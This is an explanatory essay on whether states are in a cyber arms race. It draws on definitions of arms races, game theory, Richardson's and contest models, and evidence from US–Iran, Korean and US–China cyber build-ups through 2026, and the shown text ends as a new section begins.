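# Cyber arms races and why a state can rarely leave one alone

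## What is a cyber arms race?

A cyber arms race is a competition in which two or more states build up the means to break into each other's computer systems, each partly because the others are doing so. States can use a break-in to steal information, interrupt a service such as electricity or banking, or damage machinery. The best-known case of damage is Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in June 2010 after it wrecked centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most observers attribute it to the United States and Israel. Iran then began building up its own cyber forces, and within three years an American general pointed to Iran's progress while calling for more American spending, as Craig and Valeriano recount in *Conceptualising Cyber Arms Races* (2016).

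Many more states have since joined in. In *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, Smeets (2022) counted over 40 that had publicly established a military cyber command and at least a dozen more that planned to.

### Racing, modernising and fighting crime

Craig and Valeriano use the strategist Colin Gray's 1971 definition of an arms race, in which two or more parties see each other as adversaries, are "increasing or improving their armaments at a rapid rate", and shape their forces according to what the others have done and may do next. By this definition, a build-up is an arms race only if it is abnormally fast and a rival is one reason for it. Most routine replacement of old equipment by armed forces is not an arms race.

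Scholars use different thresholds for "abnormally fast" growth. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) applies Michael Wallace's 1979 definition to military AI. Wallace took growth in defence spending of 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation as the historical norm and placed arms races above 10 per cent, sometimes as high as 20 or 25. Other researchers look for growth of 8 per cent in spending or personnel in each of three consecutive years. These thresholds are conventions, and they suit some weapons better than others. A state can improve the quality of its weapons without spending more, and much of the competition in cyberspace is over quality.

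Wallace added two conditions. The pressure to arm must come from the rivalry and not from domestic causes, so a government that enlarges its cyber units because every ministry is computerising is only modernising. The rivals must also have "roughly comparable" capabilities, which, read strictly, would exclude the United States and Iran. Gray's definition does not require this, so it fits better here, since a state with a weak army can still do real harm through a network.

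People also use "arms race" for the contest between criminals who write malicious software and the firms that block it, in which each side keeps adapting to the other. But the criminals only attack and the firms only defend. Moore, Friedman and Procaccia (2010), in *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?*, pointed out that research on computer security had long assumed this division of roles, and that it breaks down for states. Unlike a bank's security team, a military cyber command might well have a use for a flaw in software that it shares with its adversaries, because it could use the flaw to attack them.

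### What a cyber capability consists of

A cyber arms race starts with vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or hardware that let someone make a system do what its owner did not intend. Large programs contain many, nearly all of them accidental. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the product's maker does not know about and so has not fixed.

To use a flaw, someone has to write an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that takes advantage of it, and a serious target often requires several exploits chained together. Governments can write exploits themselves or buy them. Google tracked 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, *Look What You Made Us Patch*, 2026). Of the 42 it could attribute, it traced 18, with certainty or as likely, to commercial surveillance vendors, which are companies that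 sell spying tools (The Record, *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*, 2026). These figures cover only flaws that someone caught in use, so they leave out any that governments hold but haven't used. AI has also begun to do some of this work. In 2026, Google identified for the first time an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI produced.

An exploit works against a type of product, but a military planner wants to reach a specific target, such as one power grid or air-defence network. This requires access, which means knowing which machines the target runs and having a way to reach them. States that want to be able to disrupt a rival's systems in a crisis often seek access years ahead. Gaining hidden access in peacetime for this purpose is called pre-positioning, and it is similar to an army mining a bridge that it may want to destroy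 later.

The last part is the payload, which does the damage. *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* (Schneier, 2014) describes a cyberweapon as a payload joined to a delivery mechanism, the vulnerability that gets the payload into the enemy's network. Stuxnet needed four zero-days for delivery. It also relied on a Dutch agent posing as a mechanic, who helped collect intelligence on the centrifuges.

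Smeets thinks outsiders underrate the organisation behind all of this. He says a cyber force needs people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisational structure, with people first. He means linguists, lawyers and regional analysts as much as programmers. Infrastructure includes ranges, which are simulated networks where a force trains and tests its tools before using them. Lewis (2024), in *Is There a Cyber Arms Race?*, disagrees with Smeets about how many states have built such a force. He credits at least a dozen with competent forces, but says they may lack doctrine and the political will to accept the risks. The two agree on the main point, that skill and planning matter more than any single tool.

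Zero-days therefore matter less than their fame suggests. When Rob Joyce ran the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA), he told a conference that persistence and focus will get an attacker into any large network without zero-days. Many attackers still get in through badly configured systems and deceptive emails.

### What a patch does

A patch is a change to a program's code that removes a flaw. The *patch management* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, covers finding, installing and checking patches. The program's maker finds the flaw or receives a report of it, then writes and publishes a patch, which the owners of affected machines install. An exploit that relied on the flaw stops working on every patched machine.

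The delays in that sequence are long enough to matter militarily. Makers take about 150 days on average to patch flaws in industrial control systems, by Smeets's figures, and operators then take more time to install the patches. An exploit for a flaw the maker already knows about, patched or not, is called an N-day exploit. In December 2016 a Russian-backed group cut power to large parts of Ukraine, using an already known flaw to get past the protective equipment at a transmission substation.

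Patching also protects the rival, because both sides run much the same software. A few companies supply most of the world's operating systems and office programs, and they publish patches to all their customers at once. When American officials report a flaw to the maker, ministries in Beijing receive the patch along with hospitals in Ohio. Moore and colleagues considered whether a government could avoid this by arranging quiet patches for its own side or by restricting exports of the better software, and concluded that either would arouse the adversary's suspicion. This is less true of products that only one side uses, such as a country's own military software. For everything else, a state that finds a flaw must choose between having it fixed for everyone and keeping it for use against a rival.

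### How cyberweapons differ from missiles

A state can count a rival's missile silos by satellite, but it cannot count a rival's exploits. Craig and Valeriano could not measure any state's actual store of malicious code, so they used budgets and staff numbers instead. Nor can a state display an exploit to impress its enemies, because an enemy who learns enough about it can have the flaw it uses fixed.

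Cyberweapons also expire. *A matter of time*, an article on how they lose their effectiveness, notes for comparison that the newest American nuclear weapons were about 25 years old. An exploit can become useless in a day because the product's maker has fixed the flaw, perhaps without knowing that a foreign military was relying on it. A state therefore has to keep replacing its cyberweapons, and its arsenal shrinks if it pauses.

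The third difference is that cyber skills have other uses. People who can break into a network for sabotage can also break in to spy, and they know better than most how to keep others out, whereas a missile crew's skills have no such peacetime use. Lewis observes that states mostly use their cyber forces to gather intelligence and identify future targets, and that they commonly merge military and intelligence units. The victim of a break-in may be unable to tell whether its purpose is spying or sabotage. This makes a security dilemma more likely, in which steps a state takes for its own safety make others less safe.

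### The game in four boxes

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why a race can persist when neither side likes it. Suppose states A and B must each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to arm or hold back. The numbers rank the outcomes from 3 (best) to 0 (worst), with A's payoff first in each box.

| | B holds back | B arms |
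|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 2 by also holding back and 3 by arming. If B arms, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by arming. Arming is better for A in both cases, so A doesn't need to predict what B will do. B faces the same choice, so both arm and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both held back.

A game with this structure is a prisoner's dilemma because each side does better by arming, whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither arms than if both do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition as T > R > P > S, which depends only on the order of the payoffs. T is the temptation to arm alone (3 in the table), R the reward for joint restraint (2), P the punishment when both arm (1), and S the sucker's payoff for holding back alone (0).

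The box in which both arm is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. If A stops while B continues, A's payoff falls from 1 to 0. None of the other boxes is an equilibrium. When both hold back, either can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by arming, and when only one has armed, the other can go from 0 to 1 by arming too. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and here each state gets 1 when both arm but would get 2 if both held back.

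In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this kind 100 times in a row, and the colleagues did not keep to the equilibrium. John Nash, the mathematician the equilibrium is named after, replied that behaviour in a repeated game does not settle what is rational in a game played only once, like the one in the table.

It also assumes that the payoffs in the table are right. Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, argued that by the end of the Cold War they were not. His evidence suggested that each superpower most preferred joint reductions, which amounts to swapping the 3 and the 2 in the table, but believed that the other most preferred to arm alone. With those preferences, a state does best to hold back if its rival holds back and to arm if its rival arms. Since each side expected the other to arm, an observer would see the same arms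 race, but correcting the mistaken belief may be enough to end it.

### Three kinds of exit

Neither move in the table lets a state leave the game. Game theorists have studied a variant with a third move, in which a player may opt out and collect a fixed payoff, better than P and worse than R, whatever the other player does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mutual arming is then no longer an equilibrium, since either player would do better to opt out. States have no such move in cyberspace. A government can stop building weapons, but its power stations and ministries stay on the network, and its payoff still depends on what the rival does. It can give up part of its capability, and the parts differ greatly in how much the state loses by giving them up and in whether anyone else would notice.

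A state that gives up use keeps its people, exploits and access but promises not to disrupt or damage a rival's systems. It sacrifices little, and its government could reverse the promise within the hour. Rivals can observe almost nothing except the absence of attacks, which they might equally attribute to patience. The promise must also specify whether pre-positioning counts as use. If pre-positioning does not count, a rival that discovers hidden access in its own power grid has little reason to believe the promise.

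A state that gives up its stockpile reports the zero-days it holds to the makers of the affected products, who fix them. Each fix is permanent, because no one can take back a published patch, and it makes the state's own hospitals and banks safer along with its rival's. The state gives up less than it seems to, because the researchers who found the old flaws can look for new ones and, if Joyce is right, a determined force can get into most networks without any zero-days. Outsiders can see the patches but cannot know what the state has kept back.

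The most drastic step is for a state to give up its ability to build cyber weapons by disbanding its units, letting its specialists go and scrapping its tools and test ranges. Smeets's account of how long such organisations take to assemble suggests that a government that changed its mind would need years to recover. Deciding what to scrap is hard because the specialists who could attack a foreign network are often the ones guarding the state's own, so a government that kept its defenders would keep much of its ability to attack.

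## Are states really racing each other in cyberspace?

In a 2012 survey cited by Craig and Valeriano, 57 per cent of security experts and policymakers regarded the cyber arms race as a reality. Their opinion isn't enough to meet Gray's definition, which requires both unusually fast growth and a rival as one reason for it. Growth is easier to establish because governments publish some budgets and announce new commands. Reasons are harder to establish because a ministry seeking money has an incentive to name a frightening enemy, whether or not that enemy is why it wants the money.

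Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who also studied the causes of war, put growth and its reasons into one equation. Craig (2015), in *Arms Racing in Cyberspace*, describes the model in words. In symbols it is:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

Here x is what a state spends on arms, y is what its rival spends, and dx/dt is how fast x is changing. The term ky is the state's reaction to its rival, and ax is how much cost slows further spending. The constant g covers every reason to arm that does not depend on the rival's arms, such as a grievance or an ambition. The rival has an equation of the same form, with its own k, a and g. If the product of the two k's is greater than the product of the two a's, spending on both sides keeps climbing, even if neither state means harm. If both k's are zero, there is no race, however fast the budgets grow. Most of the disagreement about cyber arms races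 is about the size of k.

### Two pairs of rivals

Craig and Valeriano looked for cyber arms races between the United States and Iran and between North and South Korea. They called the study a "plausibility probe", a test of whether the idea deserved a larger study. Where they could find neither budgets nor staff numbers, they used other indicators of growth. To explain the growth, they read officials' statements and compared the dates of each side's moves.

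| State | Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Budget of the National Cyber Security Division (defence of civilian networks) | $346.5 million (2009) | $810 million (2014) |
| United States | Budget of Cyber Command (military operations) | $124 million (2010) | $447 million (2014) |
| Iran | Government cyber security budget | $3.4 million (2013) | $19.8 million (2015) |
| North Korea | Estimated number of military hackers | 500 (2009) | 6,000 (2015) |
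| South Korea | Secure web servers per million people | 14 (2003) | 2,178 (2014) |

All five rose steeply, and the American ones grew much faster than the wider budgets. In 2013 the civilian division's budget grew by 69 per cent, while that of its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, grew by 0.4 per cent. Cyber Command grew while the overall defence budget shrank.

The figures in the table are not all good measures of arming, though. Cyber Command only opened in 2010, and a new organisation nearly always grows quickly at first. Its budget also fell from $213 million to $122 million in 2012, so it fails the usual test of 8 per cent growth in three consecutive years. The civilian division fails too, because it grew by only 5 per cent in 2014. Researchers designed that test for whole military budgets, which vary less than the budget of one small unit. The North Korean numbers come from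 defectors and South Korean news organisations, and both have some reason to make the North look dangerous. South Korea's secure servers are ordinary web servers that encrypt their traffic, and Craig conceded that no rival would fear them.

Iran's figures are the least certain. Its official budget was $3.4 million in 2013, but a committee of the US Congress heard in 2012 that Iran had put more than $1 billion into its cyber capabilities. At least one of these figures must be a very poor guide to what Iran could do.

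The evidence about why states build up their cyber forces is better. Of the seven cyber incidents recorded between the United States and Iran from 2001 to 2011, the United States started six and Iran started one, the defacement of Twitter in 2009. Stuxnet destroyed 984 centrifuges, about a fifth of those at Natanz. In March 2012 Iran's supreme leader set up a Supreme Council of Cyberspace to control the country's internet policy. That August, Iran attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco with the Shamoon program, which deleted data from around 30,000 computers. In January 2013 General William Shelton, who ran the US Air Force's space command, said it was "clear that the Natanz situation generated a reaction by them" and announced 1,000 more cyber staff for that command. US Cyber Command's budget more than doubled the following year.

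That sequence fits the model, but rivalry with Iran can't explain how the American build-up began. When a congressional committee asked General Keith Alexander, Cyber Command's first commander, about the threat in 2010, he spoke of "a number of countries" that were near peers and did not single out Iran. Craig and Valeriano accept that Russia and China may have driven American spending as much as Iran did, or more, and say they cannot prove a causal link.

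North Korea started ten of the eleven cyber incidents recorded in Korea up to 2011. In 2009 attackers flooded South Korean government and bank websites with traffic. South Korea created a cyber command of about 200 people in 2010, and its defence ministry cited the North as the reason. After an attack in 2013 shut down banks and television stations, South Korea announced plans to train another 5,000 cyber troops. Craig and Valeriano found little sign that the North was reacting to the South in the same way, and they attribute its build-up mostly to aggressive intent. In Richardson's terms, the South has a large k and the North a large g. If so, the North would keep building even if the South stopped.

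### How many states have cyber forces

Four countries are too few to generalise from, so Craig also counted military units for operating in computer networks across 95 countries. In *Understanding the Proliferation of Cyber Capabilities*, the number rises from 5 in 2000 to 63 in 2017, which Craig judged notably faster than the historical spread of nuclear weapons, battleships or aircraft carriers. More states are also conducting cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *Offensive cyber power is spreading fast and changing global security* reports that a policy brief from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss foundation, put the number at 40 or more by 2019, four times the number in 2011.

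Craig then tested whether being attacked makes a country more likely to set up a unit. Each of the 1,235 cases was one country in one year, and the test recorded whether another actor had attacked that country in the previous three years. Countries that had been attacked created a unit in 19 of 194 cases (9.8 per cent), while the others did so in 32 of 1,041 (3.1 per cent). Recently attacked countries were therefore about three times as likely to create a unit, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

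But 32 of the 51 new units appeared in countries with no recent attack on record. Some of those governments may have known of intrusions that never became public, or may have been watching a neighbour. Others probably set up a unit because comparable countries had one. All 95 countries in the sample came from a list of known victims of cyber operations, so it leaves out states with no known attacks against them.

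*Capabilities and Conflict in the Cyber Domain* (Craig, 2020) found a similar pattern in a larger data set, covering 194 states. Threats and rivalries made a state more likely to acquire cyber capabilities, but so did domestic resources such as programming skill and computer science. Among rivals, greater capability was associated with more cyberattacks, which casts doubt on some governments' claim that their cyber forces are a deterrent.

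Pernik (2018), in *Preparing for Cyber Conflict*, looked at much the same history and saw "media hype" rather than a race. Armed forces began building cyber capabilities in the 1990s, and the first full-fledged command did not appear until 2010, so Pernik describes an incremental process over several decades. I think the two readings differ mostly in what they count. New units have multiplied quickly, but as Smeets showed, building a working force takes far longer than setting up a unit.

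### Washington and Beijing

The most important rivalry in 2026 is between the United States and China, and the American side is much easier to see. In its March 2026 national cyber strategy, the White House promised to "deploy the full suite of U.S. government defensive and offensive cyber operations" against its adversaries. Neither the strategy nor the accompanying executive order directly mentions China or Russia, according to *Trump calls for more aggressive responses to cyberattacks in long-awaited cyber strategy* (2026).

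Officials have been more direct in front of Congress. In *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton* (2026), Sutton, the Pentagon's senior civilian official for cyber policy, called China "the most significant and multifaceted cyber challenge to the United States". Sutton argued that China had moved beyond spying to pre-positioning inside American infrastructure, through Volt Typhoon and other groups, and concluded that "a purely defensive posture is no longer sufficient". An official with influence over the build-up thus gave a rival's conduct as a reason for it, as Gray's definition requires.

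Activity is up too. General Joshua Rudd, who heads both Cyber Command and the NSA, told the same hearing that the command had carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, 25 per cent more than in 2024, and expected to exceed that total in 2026 (Nextgov, *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says*, 2026). Rudd did not break the total down. It could include "hunt forward" missions, in which Cyber Command teams search an ally's networks for intruders at the ally's invitation, and a rise in those would mean something very different from a rise in attacks. Mission counts also measure how active a force is, not how large it is. The clearest public figures on size are still staff numbers. Cyber Command had 937 specialists in 2012 and 1,800 in 2014, and planned for about 6,000 by 2016.

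The Pentagon is also reorganising its cyber force. In August 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced "Cybercom 2.0", which the Indian news agency ANI described in *Hegseth's Cybercom 2.0* (2026) as the command's largest transformation in over 16 years. Much of the plan is about recruiting, training and keeping skilled people, whom private employers can pay more. The same month, the White House authorised private companies to take part in government-directed offensive cyber operations against transnational groups, according to *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026).

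A Pentagon cyber strategy, the first since 2023, was due to follow. Officials had promised it for the summer, and in early September three people familiar with the plan expected it within about a week, according to Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*. Officials had said its priorities were to plan cyber operations alongside airstrikes and other conventional attacks, gain an advantage over adversaries, and reorganise the force. A contractor's job advertisement said the accompanying action plan had about nine initiatives and 34 lines of effort. Parts of this predate the current administration, as the 2023 strategy already embraced "defend forward", the practice of confronting hackers close to where they operate.

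China reorganised earlier, in April 2024, when it dissolved its Strategic Support Force, which had handled space, cyber and electronic warfare since 2015. It created a separate Cyberspace Force that answers directly to the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces. China publishes neither the size nor the budget of that force. Outsiders can therefore see that Beijing has raised the status of cyber operations but not how quickly it is expanding them, so they can't make the kind of comparison that Craig and Valeriano made for the United States and Iran.

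### An exchange over AI

Craig and Valeriano wrote that proving one state is reacting to another would take direct statements from its leaders, which are rare. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments came fairly close to making such statements. The Pentagon was planning to use AI for reconnaissance, in which an attacker maps a target's systems and looks for ways in, and a source close to the Pentagon called the plans "a response" to China. In March, China's foreign ministry answered by promising all necessary measures. Chinese officials then became worried about Mythos, a model made by the American company Anthropic, and the founder of the Chinese security company 360 called for a Chinese equivalent.

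Each side in this exchange treats its own step as a reply, as states in an arms race would, but the individual statements are weak evidence of a race. The American source was anonymous and had an obvious interest in presenting a new offensive programme as defensive. Foreign ministries routinely promise necessary measures. The founder of 360 runs a business that would gain if the Chinese state paid for such a model. Nothing in the exchange shows that either government spent more because of it.

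Sutton's April testimony to Congress is stronger evidence because it was on the record and included the reason. Sutton said that hackers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were already using AI, that "first movers" would gain an advantage over those who followed quickly, and that American forces therefore had to adopt the most advanced models rapidly. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models". This reaction can occur whether or not AI really favours the attacker, because it is enough for officials on both sides to expect to lose by being late.

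### The case against calling it a race

Beckerman (2022), in *Is there a cyber security dilemma?*, calls "cyber arms race" a red herring. The argument starts from realism, the school of international relations which holds that states, having no government above them, watch each other's power and build to match it. To do this, a state must be able to compare a rival's power with its own. But neither a cyberattack nor anything else reveals the extent of the attacker's abilities or the full range of its intentions. Beckerman concludes that a state cannot be racing, because it has no known quantity to match.

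I don't think secrecy about exploits keeps states from arming against each other. During the Cold War, American intelligence greatly overestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had, and the United States stepped up its own production in response to a "missile gap" that did not exist. Poor information led to more arming then, and secrecy in cyberspace could easily have the same effect. Gray's definition of an arms race requires only "general attention" to a rival, which a state can give without an accurate count of the rival's weapons.

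Beckerman's argument about escalation is stronger. When Iran attacked Saudi Aramco in 2012, Saudi Arabia did not respond with force, although the two countries were bitter rivals already fighting proxy conflicts. As of 2022, Beckerman knew of no cyberattack between states that had escalated into conventional war. This is good evidence that cyber build-ups are less likely to start wars than battleship or missile programmes, but it leaves open whether states build up in response to each other.

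Other sceptics think the military vocabulary is wrong. The political scientist Joshua Rovner has argued that states in cyberspace are mostly engaged in an intelligence contest, in which each tries to collect more and better information than the other, to use it, and sometimes to sabotage the other. Spying has no end point, and how much a state spies depends on how many secrets are worth stealing, not on how much its rival spies. If China doubled its number of hackers, the United States would have good reason to hire more defenders, but it would have no more Chinese secrets to steal. Lewis's observation that states use their cyber forces mainly to gather intelligence fits this view. Hidden access to a water system fits it less well, because a water system holds few secrets, although Rovner counts sabotage and preparation for later conflict as part of the contest.

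Then there is the possibility that the pressure comes from home. Scholars of conventional arms races have long had a rival to Richardson's model, in which military industries, research laboratories and competition between agencies push spending up, and the enemy mainly supplies the justification. There is something to this in 2026. Otto (2026), in *Pentagon cyber chief*, reported Sutton as saying in September that demand for cyber operations "far exceeds the supply we have", and the demand in question comes from American commanders who want cyber tools for their own campaigns. Sutton described using them to deny an enemy its data before conventional fighting begins. A commander would want that against a country with no cyber force at all. The operation against Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, which Pentagon officials hold up as a model, had nothing to do with matching a Venezuelan arsenal.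 (President Trump credited a cyberattack with the power cuts there, but experts told Otto's publication, CyberScoop, that the physical attacks alone could explain them.)

The domestic account is hard to separate from a race, however, because agencies and companies point to the rival to get what they want. An agency that cites Volt Typhoon when it asks for money is more persuasive because Volt Typhoon is real. The agency may have had the request ready out of self-interest, but Congress agreed to it because of China's behaviour.

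### What would tell these accounts apart

Almost all the evidence so far comes from years in which every state was building, when every account predicts the same thing. The most useful evidence would come from a state that slowed down. If k is large, meaning that states respond strongly to each other, a cut by one side should be followed, after a delay, by slower growth on the other. If domestic pressure or espionage drives the growth, the other side should carry on as before. The 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme offered a partial test, since Craig and Valeriano hoped that progress on the nuclear issue might help to end the cyber competition. Their Iranian budget figures stop that year. Extending them and comparing Iran's spending before and after the United States left the agreement in 2018 would be a modest and worthwhile research project.

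What states build and where they put it also help show whether they are racing or only spying. An intelligence service wants long-lasting, unnoticed access to ministries, telephone networks and research laboratories. A state preparing for war wants access to power grids, ports and fuel pipelines, where there is little intelligence to collect. If a growing share of intrusions were of the second type, that would be strong evidence that states are doing more than ordinary spying, especially if the rise came soon after the other side was caught doing the same.

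If domestic pressure from agencies and contractors drives cyber spending, that spending should keep rising when the named enemy changes or relations improve, and it should follow the interests of the firms and districts that receive the money. If rivalry drives it, money should move towards whatever the rival has just shown it can do, as South Korea's did after the attacks of 2009 and 2013.

If Beckerman is right, governments pay little attention to estimates of each other's cyber arsenals when they decide how much to build. The records that could confirm this are of a different kind, intelligence assessments and budget papers that both sides keep secret. Historians could eventually check the missile gap by comparing American analysts' estimates with the missiles the Soviet Union actually had. A similar check on exploits would need both governments' files, because most of the exploits will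 have stopped working years before the archives open.

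## Why do rivals arm when both would prefer that neither did?

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by arming, whatever its rival does. But a state in that game can only arm or hold back, while a real government must also decide how much to build and guess what its rival wants. Richardson's equations describe how much each side builds, the contest model adds something to fight over, and the security dilemma covers states that want only to be safe. A state that stops arming while its rival continues fares differently in each.

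### Each side reacts to the other

Richardson, a Quaker, began putting the causes of war into equations while he was serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets out the full pair, one for each state:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

State A has arms x and state B has arms y. B has its own versions of A's reaction k, cost term a and constant g, written l, b and h. Richardson called a and b "fatigue", and g and h grievances.

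The two levels stop changing when both right-hand sides equal zero, which happens at x = (kh + bg)/(ab − kl) and y = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl). If ab is greater than kl, both sides return to these levels after any disturbance. If kl is greater, arms grow without limit. Richardson thought this could lead to war, though it could also end in bankruptcy.

Suppose that a, b, g and h are all 1, and that k and l are both 0.9. A state that ignored its rival would hold 1 unit of arms. These two react to each other, so each settles at 10 units, since 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. Nine of those 10 units are a response to the rival's arms. If k and l rise only slightly, to 0.95, each side settles at 20.

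Now suppose A scraps its whole arsenal overnight and nothing else changes. If time is measured in years, B at first disarms at a rate of 9 units a year because it has less to react to. But A still faces B's 10 units and still has its grievance, so it starts rebuilding at a rate of 10 units a year. After two years A has 5.8 units and B has 6.0. Both arsenals then grow, reaching 8.2 ten years after the cut and heading back to 10. The cut lowers arms on both sides for some years, but A's own habits then undo it.

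The outcome is different if A keeps its grievance but stops responding to B's arms, so that k falls to 0. A then settles at 1 and B at 1.9. B's arsenal shrinks by four-fifths, although B has agreed to nothing and still reacts as strongly as before. One state can also stop a runaway race this way, because stability depends on the product kl, which is zero whenever k is. A smaller cut in k can be enough. If k and l are both 1.1, arms grow without limit, but if A lowers k to 0.8, they settle at 15 for A and 17.5 for B.

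All of this depends on B reacting to A. If B instead wants 10 units whatever A does (l = 0 and h = 10), while A still has a k of 0.9 and a grievance of 1, both again settle at 10. An observer who saw only the two arsenals could not tell this pair from the original one. But if A stops reacting, it ends up with 1 unit to B's 10. This B resembles North Korea as Craig and Valeriano described it.

Richardson tested his model on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, which grew exponentially, and he counted that in the model's favour. But spending can also grow exponentially because of pressure from each country's own arms industry, or because both countries are responding to a third. Smith treats this as a serious problem for anyone who wants to test the model. The coefficient a is also hard to interpret, since a statistician who estimates it can't tell whether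 it measures exhaustion or a slow bureaucracy. Later researchers found only limited evidence of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan fitted better than most from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

A more basic objection is that the equations contain no strategy. Richardson himself described them as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Some governments have adopted rules almost that mechanical, such as Britain's policy before the First World War of keeping a fleet as large as the next two largest combined. But in the example, B follows A down from 10 to 1.9 only because its equation makes it. A government that did stop to think might ask what it could take from a rival that had just weakened itself. Richardson's model leaves that question out, because no one in it uses the arms or wins anything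 with them.

### Arming to win a prize

Economists include the prize in a contest model, which *Cyber Technology and the Arms Race* (Kanniainen, 2018) takes as the starting point for its analysis of cyberweapons. Two states, A and B, want the same thing, such as a piece of territory, worth v to each. If A spends x on arms and B spends y, A's chance of winning is x/(x + y). The winner takes the whole prize and neither side gets its spending back, so A's expected gain is vx/(x + y) − x.

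A should keep spending as long as one more unit adds at least one unit to its expected winnings. That unit adds vy/(x + y)², where v is the value of the prize, x is A's spending and y is B's. B follows the same rule, so when both spend the same amount, each spends a quarter of the prize's value. With a prize worth 100, each side spends 25 and wins half the time, for an average net gain of 25. Together they spend 50 without changing the odds. If both had disarmed and split the prize, each would have had 50.

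Joint disarmament doesn't last, because a state that spends one unit on arms when its rival has none wins everything, for a net gain of 99. In Kanniainen's version, the attacker also suffers no losses from a war with an unarmed country, because each side's losses depend on the other's military strength. Each state knows the other has this incentive to arm, so neither can trust a promise to disarm unless someone can enforce it.

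A state that drops to zero alone therefore gets nothing. A smaller cut is much cheaper, as becomes clear if A fixes its spending first and B then chooses its most profitable reply. For a prize of 100, that reply is √(100x) − x. (A's net return works out to the same number as B's spending.)

| A spends | B's best reply | A nets | B nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 20 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 30.6 |
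| 10 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 46.8 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 0 | almost 0 | 0 | almost 100 |

A can cut its spending by a fifth and lose only 0.3. B then spends less too, out of self-interest, because it needs fewer arms to beat a weaker opponent. A's losses become steep only near the bottom of the table. But B gains much more from every cut than A loses. A government that judges its safety by comparison with its rival will look at the last column and may refuse even a cut of a fifth.

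These numbers apply to a state's whole military effort. Kanniainen assumes that no one can win a war by cyber attack alone and that a state needs conventional forces to seize the prize. A state that gave up its cyber forces but kept its army would therefore move down the table but stop well short of the bottom row. How far it moved would depend on how much cyber operations add to the rest of its forces, which the baseline model does not cover. The model also does not allow a state to withdraw because the prize is not worth a fight.

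### When both sides only want to be safe

In the contest model, both states want the same thing. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, showed that states can arm against each other even when neither wants to take anything, because the arms that protect one state can also threaten another. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could also raid other countries' coasts and seize their colonies. When Germany built a fleet, the British saw it as a weapon aimed at them. They were right, but they overlooked how threatening their own fleet looked to Germany.

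Governments make arms races worse when they assume that everyone can see their good intentions. In 1949, senators asked US Secretary of State Dean Acheson whether the new NATO treaty threatened anyone. He replied that a nation that objected should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." By that reasoning, a rival's alarm proves its hostility.

The severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, which for cyberspace is an empirical question, and on whether a state can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. Jervis combined these two factors into four cases.

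| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous | A security dilemma, but both sides may be able to feel safe |
| **They look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

In the doubly dangerous case, attacking is the best way for a state to protect what it has, so peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and behave like them. Europe before 1914 came close to this, and a state that stopped building alone would have taken an enormous risk. Where offensive and defensive arms look alike but defence has the advantage, which Jervis thought true of most of history, each addition to a state's forces protects it more than it threatens its neighbour. A peaceful state can then be secure with fewer arms than its rival, so it can safely stop first.

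If offensive and defensive arms look different, a state can give up the offensive ones and let others see that it has done so. It must still pay for expensive defences and watch its rivals closely if attack has the advantage, but it has very little to fear if defence does. Jervis's example is two nuclear powers that keep their missiles on submarines. The missiles can destroy cities in retaliation but cannot find the other side's submarines, so each power can choose how many to have without worrying about the other's number. In Richardson's terms, k falls close to zero although neither side has become friendlier. The effect weakens if leaders believe that having more missiles than the other side brings political influence.

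A state that puts its money into defence may not slow a race, as Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) showed in *Arms Races and Cooperation*. Suppose new defences make each of the rival's weapons 10 per cent less effective. The rival then needs about 10 per cent more weapons to do the same damage, so that damage costs it about 10 per cent more. The higher cost is a reason to aim for less damage. If the rival aims for 10 per cent less, it builds as many weapons as before. If it aims for only 5 per cent less, it builds more.

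A state's own resilience also matters. Jervis argued that the strongest force behind the dilemma is fear of what happens to a state that holds back while its rival arms. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does instead of responding to the first ambiguous sign. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, an island with a stable government, could ignore most disturbances on the Continent until a clear aggressor emerged. Austria had strong powers on every side and could not wait, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' politics, which threatened them in turn.

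### Intrusions for warning and for attack

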